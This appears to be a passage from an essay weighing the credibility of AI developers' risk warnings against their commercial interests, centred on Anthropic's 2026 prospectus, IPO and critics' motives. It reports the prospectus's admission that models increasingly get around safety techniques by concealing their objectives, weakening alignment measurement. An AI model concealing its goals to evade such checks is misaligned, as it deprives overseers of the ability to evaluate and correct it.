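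Whether Amodei's proposal would help Anthropic against its rivals depends on who is ahead. A government limit on capability would favour companies that are behind, because the leader would have to stop at the limit while the others caught up. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's Astra impressed people. A critic could say that Amodei wanted to slow down a race he was losing, but Amodei must have known that Opus 5.5 was coming. Anthropic released it ten days after the essay, and Mowshowitz considers it clearly the best model available.

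A critic could just as easily say that a leading company wants a slowdown to preserve its lead. We can't learn much from an explanation that works whether the company is ahead or behind. Testing it would require knowing the details of a proposed limit and whether Anthropic keeps supporting that limit after its competitive position changes.

OpenAI's response also counts against the idea that the essay was meant mainly to hold back rivals. Altman had good reason to resist such an attempt, but he matched Amodei's promise to let in embedded evaluators, even if OpenAI later delivered less than he had pledged. Axios reports that days before the Anthropic employees spoke out, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also warned that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. The two companies could still share an interest in rules that burden other developers.

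Amodei's essay required little sacrifice from Anthropic, however, because most of what he asked for depends on other companies. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also found that Anthropic's central business plan is what it calls "closing the loop", in which AI improves its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

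CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the same document warns that this process could let a flawed model pass its flaws to the next one in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". This puts Anthropic in the position of Walton's smoking parent, and its explanation is that rivals would go ahead anyway. That may be true, but the warning has not required investors to give up anything. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release are stronger evidence of caution.

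### What Anthropic told its investors

Amodei was already warning about AI in 2023, when he gave his range of 10 to 25%. By December 2025 Anthropic had reportedly hired a law firm to prepare for a stock-market listing, and on 1 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The September essay therefore came during these preparations. The listing can't be the original reason for his warnings, but it gave the company a new audience for them.

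Anthropic's prospectus also gave outsiders a way to test whether the company believed its own warnings. A company's officers and directors sign its prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements in it. The State of AI expected that Anthropic would therefore no longer be able to talk about extinction with little legal risk. If the company had never believed its warnings, one might have expected its lawyers to leave them out.

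According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which also develops AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's.

The length proves little. Mills also counted 50,400 words in the filing of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have good reason to, because investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, but not over a listed risk that never materialized. Legal liability therefore makes a company's reassurances more believable, but adds much less credibility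 to its warnings.

The specific admissions are more informative. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also admitted it may fail to recognise abilities it ought to restrict.

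These passages weaken the case for Anthropic's "low" rating, which depends partly on alignment tests. They describe what might happen, so they don't refute the rating. But a customer who has read only the system card would benefit from reading them too.

The prospectus describes the risk of catastrophe more mildly than the company's leaders do. Amodei gives a percentage in public, while the prospectus says what AI "could" do. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes one version of the warning that limits the danger to systems "not developed and deployed responsibly", which seems to mean other companies' systems. Mowshowitz thought the document played down the danger "quite a lot" and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He fears AI much more than most investors do, but the difference in tone between the prospectus and the company's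 leaders is easy to see.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wants AI developers to publish a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus has to explain how a danger might hurt the shares, so Anthropic told investors that AI might progress beyond the company’s ability to evaluate new models, and that this could adversely affect its business.

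None of this frightened investors away. A private funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion on 18 November, after the essay, Coxon's resignation and the prospectus. The shares opened 34% higher the next day. Investors might have paid even more without the warnings, but it is impossible to tell because the company's nine-month revenue had also risen thirteenfold in a year. Still, the warnings did not cost Anthropic enough for the cost itself to be a reason to believe them.

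Anthropic also gave investors a more cheerful message. In a video it made for them, Amodei said that if people got AI right, "we can create an age of miracles", though he added that the company had to manage the risks carefully.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's CEO made a promise that seems to go further than the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he said Anthropic would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not make this depend on what rivals do, and he made the promise after the company had sold its shares. But Anthropic will decide for itself when it is confident enough.

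Shareholders at least can't easily force him to break the promise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, generally chooses most of the board. The founders would therefore find it hard to blame pressure from shareholders if Anthropic rushed out a dangerous model.

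### Interests on every side

The people who accuse AI companies of self-interest have interests too. When LeCun attacked Amodei and Altman, he worked for Meta, which published its models' weights and stood to lose from limits on doing so. He has since started a company based on an alternative to language models. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks made his career as a venture capitalist. All three would be worse off if fear of AI led to strict rules.

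Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, foresaw part of this in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He judged that doubts about superintelligence were still mostly honest. But he thought AI companies would have a strong profit motive to encourage such doubts to avoid regulation, just as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had encouraged doubts about the harms of their own products. He expected the tactic to work well because the subject is so uncertain and there were already many genuine sceptics to quote.

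Baum's argument doesn't explain why developers became some of the most vocal in warning about superintelligence. It better fits their behaviour when a bill would burden them, as SB 1047 would have. It also gives no reason to dismiss LeCun's technical arguments, since an honest sceptic can be useful to a company without speaking on its behalf.

Safety groups benefit from public concern about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where video creators who cover romance novels, climate change and tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. The organisations behind such efforts would presumably lose donors if people stopped worrying. They have far less money at stake than a company worth $2 trillion, but this may matter less than it seems, because in the experiments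 by Moore and colleagues, merely working for one side biased people's private judgements.

So having an interest no longer distinguishes one party from another, but the direction of the interest still does, because readers can use it to predict what each party will say. The interested developer in the earlier worked example calls 98% of safe systems and 70% of dangerous ones "low risk". The example can be extended with a safety group that leans the other way and calls only half of the safe systems and 5% of the dangerous ones "low risk". The two are assumed to make their mistakes independently, and a reader again starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous.

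| Developer | Safety group | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" | Warning | 25% |
| "Low risk" | "Low risk" | 2% |
| Warning | Warning | 88% |

Readers learn almost nothing when two parties with opposing interests each say what those interests would lead people to expect, but they learn a great deal when the two agree, even though neither is impartial.

AI has at least one such agreement, between Hubinger's admission about superintelligence and the low grades that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the companies for existential safety. This agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because many people at Anthropic and in the safety groups came from the same small movement and learned to fear AI from the same writers. The same admission from Sacks would be much more surprising, as would a statement from the institute that the danger had passed.
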